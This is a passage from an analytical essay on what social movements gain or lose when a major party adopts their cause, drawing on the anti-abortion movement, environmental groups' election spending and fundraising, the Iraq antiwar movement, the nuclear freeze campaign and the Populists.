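Reagan's first appointment to the Supreme Court, in 1981, was Sandra Day O'Connor, who had supported abortion rights as a state legislator. Christian Right leaders felt betrayed. In 1992, she joined the 5–4 majority that reaffirmed the core of *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority, and the only justice appointed by a Democrat, Byron White, voted to overturn *Roe*.

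After *Casey*, the movement and its allies demanded better evidence of what a nominee would do. In 2005 conservatives forced President George W. Bush to withdraw the nomination of Harriet Miers, whose views they considered uncertain, and Bush chose Samuel Alito instead. Before the 2016 election, Donald Trump published lists of possible nominees and promised to appoint judges who opposed abortion. He appointed three justices, who joined Alito and Clarence Thomas on June 24, 2022, to overturn *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

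The closer screening seems to have made a large difference. Two of the five new justices appointed by Reagan and George H. W. Bush voted to overturn *Roe*, compared with four of the five appointed by Republican presidents between 2005 and 2020.

Six Republican appointees sat on the Court in 2022, and overturning *Roe* took five votes. If each of the six had voted to overturn it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least five votes would have been

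6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

The probability is about 4 percent at the earlier rate of two in five and about 66 percent at the later rate of four in five. Ten justices are too few to give reliable probabilities, and justices don't decide independently, but the calculation shows how much a party's choice of justices can matter to its allied cause. It also fits the argument of Bawn and colleagues that groups do better by selecting officials than by lobbying them afterwards.

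Luck mattered too. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and the deaths of two justices opened seats that Republicans could fill. The alliance with the party made sure that a Republican president would use these openings for the movement's cause.

#### The movement's role in campaign money

The legal historian Mary Ziegler writes in *Dollars for Life* (2022) that leaders of the anti-abortion movement decided they needed a new Supreme Court majority, which only Republican victories could give them. They came to see limits on campaign spending as an obstacle to those victories. James Bopp, the lawyer for the National Right to Life Committee, became one of the country's leading opponents of such limits.

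Anti-abortion groups won Supreme Court cases in 1986 and 2007 that loosened the rules on political spending. Bopp also worked on the early stages of *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. Ziegler argues that the growth of outside spending weakened the Republican establishment and helped outsiders like Trump. Business groups and others were attacking the same rules, so it is hard to know how much would have changed without the movement. But Ziegler's account suggests that an allied movement can change who holds power in its party, as well as what the party promises.

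#### After Roe

The *Dobbs* decision let states ban abortion, and about a dozen soon enforced near-total bans. The decision reduced abortions less than activists had hoped. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, estimated more than a million abortions in the United States in 2023, the most in over a decade.

*Dobbs* also made the party's position much harder for voters to overlook. In 2022 and 2023 seven states voted directly on abortion, and the abortion-rights side won in all of them, including conservative Kansas and Kentucky. The platform that Republicans adopted in July 2024, which Trump had shaped, no longer called for a constitutional amendment or a national ban. It left abortion laws to the states and supported access to birth control and in vitro fertilization.

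Opponents of abortion therefore lost part of their party's commitment within about two years of their greatest victory. They could not easily take their votes to the Democrats. But they kept the Court's decision, which a party platform cannot reverse.

### How long the main gains took

The table compares when each party took up a demand with when the movement obtained it. Choosing a date for adoption takes some judgment. For the right to bargain, the table uses 1936, when the alliance began.

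| Demand | Party's commitment | Main gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on injunctions against strikes | Democrats, 1908 | 1932 | 24 years |
| A legal right to bargain collectively | Democrats, 1936 | 1935 | gained a year earlier |
| Repeal of Taft-Hartley | Democrats, 1948 | none | more than 75 years so far |
| The end of *Roe v. Wade* | Republicans, 1980 | 2022 | 42 years |

The last delay is 46 years if counted from the weaker platform of 1976. Opponents of abortion won smaller gains sooner, such as a 2003 federal ban on one method of late abortion, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2007.

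These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that a movement may not get its main gain soon after a party adopts its cause. A party that expects to govern again can maintain a promise for decades. This is valuable to a movement with permanent members, such as a church or a union, but much less valuable to a cause that has to succeed by a certain date.

The delays also make early verdicts on an alliance unreliable. In 2015 Schlozman wrote that the Christian Right's attempts to roll back cultural liberalism had "met with little success". Labor's alliance would have looked more successful in 1950 than in 2021.

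### The case for pressure from outside

Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist and sociologist, thinks movements of poor people win more by causing trouble than by joining parties. She and Richard Cloward argued this in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* compares their view with Schlozman's.

Piven argues that politicians win by holding a majority together, so they avoid issues that divide it. Movements gain power by forcing those issues into the open through strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. Supporters of the governing party then begin to quarrel, and its leaders offer reforms to keep them from leaving. Party leaders can safely ignore a loyal group because it poses no such threat.

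The Wagner Act is good evidence for Piven's argument, because it followed mass strikes and came before labor's alliance with the Democrats. The civil rights movement also supports the argument. Milkis and colleagues point out that the movement kept up protests and pressure while working with President Lyndon Johnson, and it won the landmark laws of 1964 and 1965. The Christian Right put little pressure on Reagan and obtained no comparable law.

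But civil rights leaders also bargained with the party. In 1964 most moderate leaders accepted a compromise that seated Mississippi's regular delegation at the Democratic convention. Johnson and other Democratic leaders had warned them that an unruly convention would lose the party the support of several border states and the chance of a historic landslide that would give it a mandate for further reform. Protest made the Civil Rights Act urgent, but the bill still needed votes from both parties in the Senate, and Johnson accepted weaker enforcement powers to win Republican support.

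Schlozman replies to Piven mainly that disruption can win concessions in a crisis, but crises pass and few movements can keep up militant action for decades. He cites the National Welfare Rights Organization, an impressive movement of the 1960s and 1970s that quickly fell apart. An alliance with a party gives a movement some protection after the public has stopped paying attention. Piven accepts part of this. She and Cloward wrote that organizers should build organizations in quiet periods, and they spent years on a voter registration campaign that helped bring about a 1993 federal law.

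Schlozman concedes that an alliance isn't always the best route. The gay rights movement won same-sex marriage largely by changing how people thought about gay couples, and Schlozman admits he might have advised it badly. Environmentalists, feminists and the civil rights movement also achieved major reforms without becoming what he calls anchoring groups. His case for alliance is strongest for movements that want to change who holds national power over the long run.

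#### What studies of movements have found

Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, on the political effects of 54 movements or movement organizations. They rated the influence as strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one.

This encouraging record probably overstates movements' influence, because researchers mostly study large movements and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings. Of the 24 analyses of labor, Black civil rights and feminism, only 3 found weak or no influence. Of the remaining 30, 13 found influence that was weak, absent or negative. Most of the studies also looked at a single policy, which may not have been the one the movement cared about most.

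The review does not settle the dispute between Piven and Schlozman, because it did not compare movements that joined parties with movements that stayed outside them. It does help show when each approach is likely to work. Protest had its clearest effects early in the policy process, when movements try to get an issue onto the agenda. It seemed to help less with a bill's content or passage, where a movement needs allies who can write and vote for laws.

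In 47 of the 50 cases where movements had a positive effect, the size of that effect also depended on circumstances, most often which party held power. Amenta and colleagues conclude that an American movement with far-reaching goals probably needs a favorable party in office, an issue already on the agenda, strong organization, credible arguments and a way to reward or punish politicians at elections.

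A movement can meet that last condition without joining a party. The Townsend Plan, an organization of older Americans, began in 1934 and soon gained almost a million members. It demanded pensions of $200 a month and endorsed candidates who supported the plan. Studies by Amenta and others found that its local strength helped those candidates win and that the legislators it had endorsed increased spending on old-age programs. The movement never won the $200 pension, and opponents used the size of the demand to turn the public against more modest pension bills that the movement also supported.

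## What money and organization reach the cause itself

A movement can reward or punish politicians only while it has its own money and people. Adoption by a major party may bring the movement more of both. It may also draw them away to the party or its candidates, or leave supporters feeling that the work is done.

### Where a cause's money comes from

A cause's organizations get most of their money from membership dues, individual gifts and foundation grants. Some comes from party-aligned donors, who support the cause partly because they want the party that adopted it to win.

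American law limits what each kind of organization can do with the money:

- A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but it can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates.
- An advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and do some campaigning, but its donors get no deduction.
- A political action committee (PAC) collects contributions of limited size and gives limited amounts to candidates.
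- A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) is an advocacy group with a charity and two political committees attached, according to Ballotpedia's *League of Conservation Voters*. One of the committees, LCV Victory Fund, is a super PAC.

Large grants can come with conditions. *Greens, Fears and Dollars*, a polemical opinion column in The Nation, alleges that in the 1990s the Pew Charitable Trusts and other foundations rejected grant applications from small environmental groups that did not conform. Any group that relies on a few big donors runs this risk, whether the donors are loyal to a foundation's strategy or to a party.

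### What environmentalists spend on elections

LCV's election spending more than tripled between 2016 and 2024. The 2016 and 2018 figures below come from Roll Call's *League of Conservation Voters' Political Arm Shows Some Midterm Muscle* (2018), the 2020 figure from Maysmith's *Pre-Election Memo* (2020), and the 2022 and 2024 totals from Axios' *Environmental group plans to mobilize "energy bill voters"* (2026). The figure for planned 2026 spending comes from NOTUS's *LCV Victory Fund Will Spend at Least $50 Million Backing Democrats*.

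| Election | President's party at the time | Election spending by LCV Victory Fund and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Democratic | $45 million |
| 2018 | Republican | $80 million (planned) |
| 2020 | Republican | $115 million |
| 2022 | Democratic | over $100 million |
| 2024 | Democratic | nearly $164 million |
| 2026 | Republican | at least $50 million (planned) |

These are mostly LCV's own totals, and they may not all cover the same affiliates. Still, they kept growing under Biden, both from the 2018 midterms to those of 2022 and from the 2020 presidential election to that of 2024. In 2024 environmentalists had the Inflation Reduction Act to defend and a party to help them defend it. Axios (2024) called the climate movement "a permanent fixture of Democratic politics".

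Very little of this money stays with the cause. LCV Victory Fund spent $81.7 million in the 2024 cycle and finished the year with less than $600,000 in the bank, according to ProPublica's *Lcv Victory Fund*. Much of the money also came from the cause, since LCV itself supplied almost $27.7 million, about three fifths, of the roughly $44.7 million the super PAC had raised by the end of July 2024. LCV doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of its contribution came from ordinary members and how much from wealthy Democrats.

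Other money goes to candidates without passing through the cause's budget. Donors use GiveGreen, a fundraising platform that LCV Victory Fund runs with the political arm of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), to give to candidates who support environmental protection. They had given more than $50 million by September 2024, compared with just under $45 million in the whole 2020 cycle, according to LCV's *GiveGreen Continues Record-Breaking Cycle* (2024).

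The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental organizations, had total revenue of $169 million in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sierra Club*. LCV and its affiliates spent nearly as much on one election cycle. That spending pays for campaign advertising and canvassing, most of which ends on election day. It may still have been worthwhile, since environmental bills now get almost all their votes from Democrats.

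The advertising may not promote the cause's demand. Cama (2026), in *Green super PAC to target 'energy bill voters' in midterms*, reported that for the 2026 midterms LCV Victory Fund focused on "energy bill voters", who might respond to promises of lower utility costs. That is a sensible way to elect Democrats, but a new member of Congress learns little from it about how many voters want action on climate change.

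Party committees raise large sums, but they spend them on elections rather than on grants to allied causes. In 2025 the committee that works to elect House Democrats raised $115 million, according to Axios' *The 2026 midterms spending explosion has begun* (2026). That was more than twice the minimum LCV planned to spend in the whole 2026 cycle, so even a wealthy cause is only one of the party's many sources of help.

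### Donations under friendly and hostile presidents

Fundraisers for environmental groups believe that supporters give more when an opponent governs. Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club from 1992 to 2010, said that small gifts fell when Washington seemed sympathetic to the environment, as reported by Bravender (2023), in *Green groups are laying off staff. What gives?*

In a 1995 article for *Resources* magazine, Jerrell Richer examined the tax records of 29 large environmental groups from 1980 to 1994. After accounting for each group's fundraising, government grants and other characteristics, Richer found that the average group received about $1.5 million (11 percent) more in years with a Republican president. A one-point rise in unemployment was associated with a drop of about 6 percent in the amount received, so a two-point rise would cancel the gain. But only three of the fifteen years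 had a Democratic president (1980, 1993 and 1994), so anything else unusual about those years could distort the result.

In *Growing the Green Giant*, Coley and Schachle (2021) studied the Sierra Club's membership over a longer period, from 1960 to 2016. Membership grew faster under Republican presidents, even after they accounted for carbon emissions, unemployment, education and population. Which party controlled the House or Senate made no detectable difference.

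The totals by decade, calculated from their figures, are less tidy.

| Decade | Years with a Republican president | Members at start | Members at end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2 | 16,066 | 114,336 | 21.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 7 | 114,336 | 181,773 | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 9 | 181,773 | 629,532 | 13.2% |
| 1990–2000 | 3 | 629,532 | 641,679 | 0.2% |
| 2000–2010 | 8 | 641,679 | 605,889 | −0.6% |

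The club grew fastest in the 1960s, mostly under Democrats, partly because it stopped requiring new members to find two sponsors. It also had fewer members in 2010 than in 2000, even though a Republican was president for eight of those years. Membership rose by more than 90,000 between 2000 and 2001 and peaked in 2004, then slipped during George W. Bush's second term and fell by nearly 60,000 when Barack Obama took office. A hostile president seems to boost membership mostly in the first few years in office.

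The Reagan years fit this pattern. The Sierra Club gained about 145,000 members between 1980 and 1982. In *The Environmental Complex*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Poole (1982) agreed that environmental groups were gaining members and money, and attributed this partly to their "skillful exploitation" of Reagan's policies.

The end of that boom fits the pattern less well. The Wilderness Society fell from 404,000 members in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993, and Greenpeace USA fell from 2.5 million to 1.7 million, according to High Country News. For most of that time the president was still a Republican, George H. W. Bush. The NRDC, however, grew over the same three years.

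Donations to environmental groups surged again after Donald Trump's first election. Axios' *Fundraising by environmental groups spikes under Trump* (2019) compared the tax filings of 18 groups for 2015 and 2017 and found a median increase in donations of 30 percent, though two groups raised slightly less. Axios warned that a stronger economy may have contributed, and that Oceana, whose donations rose most, had received large foundation gifts for work around the world.

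After Trump left office, the Sierra Club, the NRDC and Defenders of Wildlife laid off staff in 2023. The Sierra Club's new director had inherited an annualized deficit of $40 million. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity told Bravender that groups had hired while donations were high under Trump, then saw their income fall back to its old level while their expenses stayed high. Inflation and competition from other urgent causes made things worse.

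Trump's return in 2025 did not help every environmental group raise money. Individual donations to Friends of the Earth fell by 11 percent, which its president blamed on inflation, changes in online advertising and donors' fatigue after years of hearing about Trump. Earthjustice, which sues the government, reported more support than in Trump's first term, and Suckling's group also raised more (Bravender, 2025, *Enviros are reeling in Trump's 'scorched-earth' second term*).

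Gelles, Brown and Zraick (2025) reported in *Environmental groups face 'generational' setbacks under Trump* that the NRDC had its second-best fundraising year ever in the twelve months to June 2025 and its best in 2021. Its accounts run to June, so both years probably include a change of president and are weak evidence either way.

On balance, donations to a typical group seem to rise by 10 to 30 percent when the opposing party governs, though the increase is uneven and may be smaller than it used to be. A cause adopted by one party therefore raises the most money when that party can't pass anything, and its income falls just when it needs staff to help write and defend a law.

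A group can plan for this. Suppose it raises $13 million a year under a hostile president and $10 million under a friendly one. If it hires enough staff to spend the full $13 million, it will run a $3 million deficit each year after its ally wins. If it spends $11.5 million every year instead, the surplus from four hostile years will cover the deficit from four friendly ones. Suckling's group built a reserve fund for this purpose, but holding money back is hard to justify to donors who gave because they were alarmed.

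### What winning power does for legislators' funds

A cause's donations may fall after its party wins, but the party's legislators tend to raise more. In *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?*, Cox and Magar (1999) used changes in control of Congress, especially the Republican victory of 1994, to measure how much more money members receive when their party is in the majority. They studied contributions from PACs that give mainly to gain access to lawmakers, and accounted for members' committee seats and voting records.

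Being in the House majority was worth about $36,000 per member in contributions from corporate and trade association PACs. For the 230 House Republicans elected in 1994, that totals roughly $8.3 million. A Senate majority was worth more per member in dollars but less as a share of the money senators raised.

This money goes to legislators' campaigns, and the cause has no claim on it. Some of it may come from the cause's opponents, because an industry that expects new regulation has good reason to seek access to the people writing it. For example, if a member receives $20,000 from a cause and $100,000 from business PACs, and victory adds $36,000 from business, the cause's share of the total falls from 17 to 13 percent, even though the cause gave as much as before.

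The estimate predates super PACs, so the amounts are out of date, but the incentive to pay whoever is in power remains.

### The movement against the Iraq war

A cause can lose activists as well as donors when an allied party wins. The best evidence comes from Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas's *Party in the Street* (2015), a study of the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They use "the party in the street" to mean the people who belong to both a party and a movement. These people decide for themselves where to put their effort, without any formal bargain between leaders.

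Research teams surveyed more than 10,000 people at most of the largest national protests between 2004 and 2010. Protesters answered questions about their party, the organizations they belonged to and their reasons for coming. An earlier article, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), used 5,398 of these surveys, collected at 27 protests from January 2007 to December 2009. It also used interviews with movement leaders and observation of meetings, lobbying days and vigils.

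The alliance with Democrats helped the antiwar movement at first. Opposition to President George W. Bush brought Democrats to the protests, and they made up 36 to 54 percent of protesters at the peak, according to Reason's book review *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006, about 100,000 people rallied in Washington on January 27, 2007, to demand that Congress end the war. Two days later, 1,000 activists lobbied their representatives.

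By October 2009, nine months into Obama's presidency, antiwar protests were drawing only hundreds of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011). Democrats fell from 37 percent of protesters in January 2009 to 19 percent in November, while members of third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent, according to a University of Michigan release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011).

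The movement's main coalition, United for Peace and Justice, once had a paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million. By 2010 it relied on volunteers and had less than $100,000 to spend.

Heaney and Rojas attribute the collapse to party identity, which they found to be stronger and longer lasting than identity with a movement. Protesting the war fit with being a Democrat under Bush, but under Obama it meant protesting a Democratic president. Democrats who still disliked the war tended to trust Obama to deal with it, and many turned to health care, the party's new priority. MoveOn, a liberal group with a largely Democratic membership, also shifted to health care. Its departure weakened the broad antiwar coalitions and left smaller, more radical ones.

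The surveys support several parts of this account. Hostility to Republicans made Democrats more likely to attend antiwar rallies, and Democrats were more likely than others to drop out over time and to think Obama was managing the wars well. People who identified strongly with social movements were more likely to stay. In September 2013, when Obama was considering strikes on Syria, only 19 percent of 227 people surveyed at rallies were Democrats, according to *Party in the Street*.

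#### Other explanations for the collapse

The fall in the Democratic share can't directly account for most of the decline. Suppose half of the 100,000 protesters in January 2007 were Democrats and everyone else had kept coming. If enough Democrats had left to reduce their share to 20 percent, the crowd would still have been 62,500. The actual crowds shrank to hundreds, so nearly all the other protesters must have stopped coming too.

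Heaney and Rojas would reply that the movement lost critical mass. Without Democrats, the large coalitions fell apart, and the remaining activists had less reason to travel to a small protest. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than the change in who attended.

The war in Iraq was also becoming less urgent. American deaths there fell sharply after 2007, and Bush agreed to a timetable for withdrawal before leaving office. This probably reduced protest turnout, but it doesn't explain why Democrats in particular left. The war in Afghanistan was growing, and more than 1,500 American troops died there in Obama's first term, nearly three times as many as under Bush, but no mass protest followed.

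The financial crisis of 2008–2009 made money scarce. In their concluding chapter, *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, Heaney and Rojas accept that the crisis and exhaustion both contributed to the antiwar movement's decline. But they found that the movement lost funders, organizations and activists disproportionately from the Democratic side. Protest attendance had also started to drop in 2007, before the worst of the crisis.

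It is less clear whether activists or their leaders gave up first. Heaney and Rojas conclude that individuals lost interest in 2007 and 2008 while the main organizations were still trying to mobilize them, and that leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010. David Swanson, an antiwar activist who reviewed their book for ZNetwork, thinks this understates the leaders' responsibility. He writes that in early 2007 MoveOn polled its members on a Democratic bill that funded the war with weak restrictions, but not on a rival plan to pay only for withdrawal. If he is right, some members may have followed the party because their organization offered them nothing else. Swanson agrees with Heaney and Rojas that the movement suffered from its ties to the party.

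More recent events suggest that an opponent in the White House isn't enough to revive a movement. In February 2026 Trump began a war with Iran, and by May only 36 percent of Americans supported it. Protest stayed muted, even though party identity should have drawn Democrats back into the streets. In *How anti-war movements rise, fade, and endure*, Rojas (2026) acknowledges the muted response and suggests that people hesitate to criticize even an unpopular war, especially early on.

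Rojas now advises peace groups to build support in both parties and avoid aligning strongly with either. The 2015 book was more favorable to the alliance and concluded that working with Democrats had probably been the best strategy available. Without Democrats, the protests might never have grown as large as they did before they collapsed.

### Groups that kept their strength

The Sierra Club also lost supporters when Obama took office, but its drop of nearly 60,000 was only about a tenth of its membership. The club had local chapters, organized hikes and a full-time staff, and it found things to fight under a friendly president, such as the Keystone XL oil pipeline. It also asked less of people than the antiwar movement, which needed them to travel to Washington and march. People who have stopped caring may keep paying dues for years, so steady membership can hide a loss of active volunteers.

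A movement can stay very close to a party and still make trouble for it, as the Tea Party did. Of the three movements *Party in the Street* compares, the Tea Party was the closest to a party and the most successful, according to a review on the political science site Good Authority. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, kept furthest from party politics, and its hostility to parties put off potential supporters.

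The Tea Party was growing while a Democrat was president, so its early success doesn't show that it could have survived its own party's victory. It also had wealthy donors who wanted lower taxes, whereas the antiwar movement was always short of money. But the antiwar movement could have run primary challengers against its own party's incumbents, as the Tea Party did. Heaney and Rojas suggest this, along with raising money from donors outside the party and preparing supporters to keep campaigning after a victory.

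Unions, which grew rapidly after the Wagner Act, are the clearest case of organizations that gained strength while their ally governed. Members had a reason to stay no matter who was president, because the union bargained over their pay. Their dues gave the union an income that didn't depend on alarm about an opponent.

The Inflation Reduction Act also offered some environmental groups a new source of income, but one that was easier to take away. Rewiring America, a nonprofit that promotes electric heating and appliances, had revenue of $621,000 in 2023 and was due to receive $490 million in federal grants under the law. After Trump returned to office, his administration had the funds frozen, and in May 2025 the group cut 28 percent of its staff.

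## How parties dilute or take for granted the causes they adopt

A cause can keep its money and members and still get little from the party that adopted it. The party may dilute the demand by taking up a weaker version under the same name. It may also capture the cause, relying on its supporters' votes without doing much to earn them because the other party isn't competing for those votes. Democrats left labor's bills largely intact but could not get them through the Senate, which is a different problem from dilution.

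### The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons

The closest American precedent for the pause demand is the nuclear freeze campaign of 1980–1984. Its members also wanted governments to halt a technology, and a major party endorsed them within four years.

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, presented the idea in 1979 to a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a pacifist and environmentalist organization. Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately and jointly stop the nuclear arms race", according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Both countries would end all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them, and each would have to be able to check that the other had done so. Because the halt would be mutual, supporters could not easily be accused of disarming their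 own country.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a plan that Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, drew up for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", and would enter electoral politics only after that.

The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot. In November 1980, voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze, the same day Ronald Reagan carried the state. His administration's arms buildup, and some officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war, then frightened many more people into joining the movement. On June 12, 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, close to a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. That autumn ten states voted on freeze measures, and only Arizona rejected one. The wording varied, according to the National Academies'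 *The Nuclear Freeze*, but every version sought a verifiable freeze by both superpowers.

### How Congress rewrote the demand

The nuclear freeze campaign planned to leave electoral politics for last, but in March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. The next month the Federation of American Scientists credited them with having "shaped the vehicle" for the popular revolt against the arms race. The federation thought the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement" whose supporters would vote out legislators who opposed it.

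The demand changed as it moved from the campaign to Congress and then to the Democratic Party.

| Version | When the halt would begin | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's call | Immediately, by joint agreement | Both sides must be able to verify it |
| Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, March 1982 | Once the two governments "decide when and how" | Advisory |
| House resolution, May 1983 | Once the two governments "decide when and how" | Advisory; exempts submarines; lapses unless arms reductions follow |
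| Democratic platform, July 1984 | After temporary halts on selected weapons | Needs a Democratic president and matching Soviet steps |

Forsberg had asked the two governments to adopt a freeze. Under the congressional versions, the governments would decide when and how to achieve one, which could take years. A legislator could support such a resolution and still vote for new weapons in the meantime.

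Even the softer wording failed at first. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a resolution backing Reagan's approach to arms talks. Democrats gained 26 House seats in November and tried again in the spring.

This time the debate took 42 hours over six days, as Mackay reported in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Much of it was about whether the resolution would bind the president's negotiators, and the sponsors could not give a consistent answer. Bob Michel, the Republican leader, compared supporting the resolution to "trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello".

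In March the House rejected amendments that would have exempted Reagan's buildup or made the freeze optional, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. But before the final vote, opponents added a provision to revoke the freeze if negotiated arms reductions did not follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time", and left the negotiators to decide what was reasonable. The final text also left submarines out of the freeze, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

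The House passed the nuclear freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, with 60 Republicans in favor. Democrats called it a victory, while Michel said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Reagan considered the amended text "greatly improved" but still would not support it, according to *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan*.

Three weeks later the House voted 239–186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that could carry ten warheads. Because only 186 members voted against the missile and at most ten did not vote, at least 82 of the 278 members who had just endorsed a freeze must have voted for the MX.

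The Republican-controlled Senate never passed a freeze. On October 31 it voted 58–40 to set aside Kennedy's attempt to attach one to another bill, according to Voteview. Democrats held 45 seats, so at least a few must have voted with the majority.

In July 1984 the Democratic platform endorsed negotiating a comprehensive nuclear freeze, but only after temporary halts to certain tests and deployments. Senator Alan Cranston had centered his campaign for the presidential nomination on the freeze and dropped out after the New Hampshire primary, so party leaders had little evidence that freeze supporters would punish them for a weaker promise. The nominee, Walter Mondale, backed the freeze and lost 49 states in the general election.

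The softer wording gained votes, and the original demand might never have passed either chamber. But the campaign gave up its demand for an immediate halt in exchange for a resolution with no legal force.

### How the campaign lost its momentum

News coverage of the freeze fell rapidly after 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, and Mondale's defeat damaged the campaign further. In 1987 it merged with SANE, an older disarmament group. Unlike the later movement against the Iraq war, the freeze movement shrank after its party lost.

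Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, used the nuclear freeze movement to explain how American political institutions deal with protest. Those institutions reflect James Madison's plan for a government that discontented groups can easily enter but not easily control. In Meyer's account, politicians and arms control experts who disliked Reagan's policies took up the freeze because it was a popular way to oppose him, then turned it into the kind of gradual arms control they already favored. Many activists moved into lobbying and election work, and those who held out for a full freeze lost much of their audience.

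All of this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Kennedy needed votes, and activists who had spent two years trying to reach Congress had little reason to complain when its members took an interest.

Reagan also countered the freeze campaign effectively by proposing deep cuts in nuclear weapons, which sounded bolder than a freeze but let the buildup continue until talks succeeded. *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, another encyclopedia article, lists this among the reasons the campaign missed its main goal, along with poor coordination with antinuclear groups in Europe.

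Meyer and Laschever, in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, describe five ways a movement can leave something lasting behind when it enters institutions: through individuals, ideas, laws, new government bodies and formal recognition of its organizations. By 1984 the nuclear freeze campaign had spread an idea, but no law required anyone to stop building weapons and no agency existed to bring about a freeze. By contrast, when public excitement about pollution faded in the 1970s, environmentalists already had the Environmental Protection Agency and several strong laws to defend.

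### Whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy

Wittner takes a much more favorable view and argues that the freeze campaign, with help from other disarmament groups, had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. Henry Maar's history *Freeze!* makes a similar case. According to the Arms Control Association's review, Maar shows that the campaign changed the terms of debate and significantly affected Reagan's rhetoric and policies.

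Officials took the campaign seriously. In spring 1982 the White House created an interdepartmental group to counter its influence on public opinion. Reagan had already borrowed an idea from protesters in Europe in November 1981, when he offered to cancel new medium-range missiles there if the Soviets scrapped theirs, a proposal known as the zero option. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, according to History News Network. The administration meant to undercut the protesters, but in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty on much the same terms.

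The obvious rival explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev. No treaty came until after he took power in 1985, when the freeze campaign was already in decline. The zero option came before the American campaign's biggest successes, so European protesters deserve more of the credit for it. American activists probably made it harder for Reagan to avoid arms talks, which helped once there was a Soviet leader willing to negotiate.

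One part of Forsberg's demand became law in 1992, when Congress passed a bill suspending American nuclear tests. Hatfield was again among the sponsors, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill. The suspension lasted for decades.

The Democrats, whose platform had endorsed the freeze, did not regain the White House until 1993, so the campaign's gains came mostly from Republican presidents under pressure and from members of both parties in Congress.

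### The Populists and free silver

A party can also take one part of a cause's program and leave most of the rest. This happened to the People's Party, or Populists, a farmers' party that won more than a million votes in the 1892 presidential election. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Ignatius Donnelly and the 1892 Populist Platform*, its program included a graduated income tax, government ownership of the railroads, an eight-hour working day and the direct election of senators. Populists also wanted the government to store farmers' crops and coin silver freely. More silver money would have raised prices and made farmers' debts easier to repay.

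Silver gradually crowded out the Populists' other demands, especially after the movement spread to the western mining states and began winning elections in alliance with Democrats. Inheritage's *Sold Out* quotes the historian John Hicks, who wrote that the free-silver Populist "took seriously only the plank that he favored".

In July 1896 the Democrats adopted free silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan. The Populists met later that month and had to decide whether to nominate him too. Many western Populists wanted to, but many southerners objected because Democrats in their states had used fraud and violence against them. According to Macmillan's *The People's Party and the Election of 1896*, the choice was even harder because Bryan's running mate, Arthur Sewall, was a bank president and railroad director. The convention nominated Bryan but paired him with a Populist, Tom Watson, while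 the Democrats kept Sewall.

Bryan lost, and the Populists never recovered as a national party. Free silver also failed, and Congress formally put the country on the gold standard in 1900. But the income tax, which the Democrats had also endorsed in 1896, and the direct election of senators both became constitutional amendments in 1913. The demand that a party finds most useful in a campaign may not be the one most likely to succeed.

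When the Populists nominated Bryan, the Democratic candidate, they gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to take votes from him.

### Why a party neglects its most loyal voters

Black Americans have faced this problem for much of their history. In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), Frymer argues that competition between two parties gives politicians reasons to avoid Black Americans, even though it should make them court every group.

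A chapter on swing voters from Brookings (2016) places every voter on a scale from −100 (a certain Democrat) to +100 (a certain Republican). Democrats may help a voter at −100 get to the polls, but neither party gains much by trying to persuade that voter, so both concentrate on people near the middle. If nearly all of a group's members are at one end, their own party can take them for granted and the other party can write them off.

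Frymer adds that if party leaders think swing voters dislike the group, they neglect it and also keep a visible distance from it. The group's members may resent this, but most stay because the other party offers them even less.

A little arithmetic shows why the threat to leave matters so much. When a party makes an appeal to a group, its lead over its rival changes by roughly

*t* − 2*s* + 2*d*

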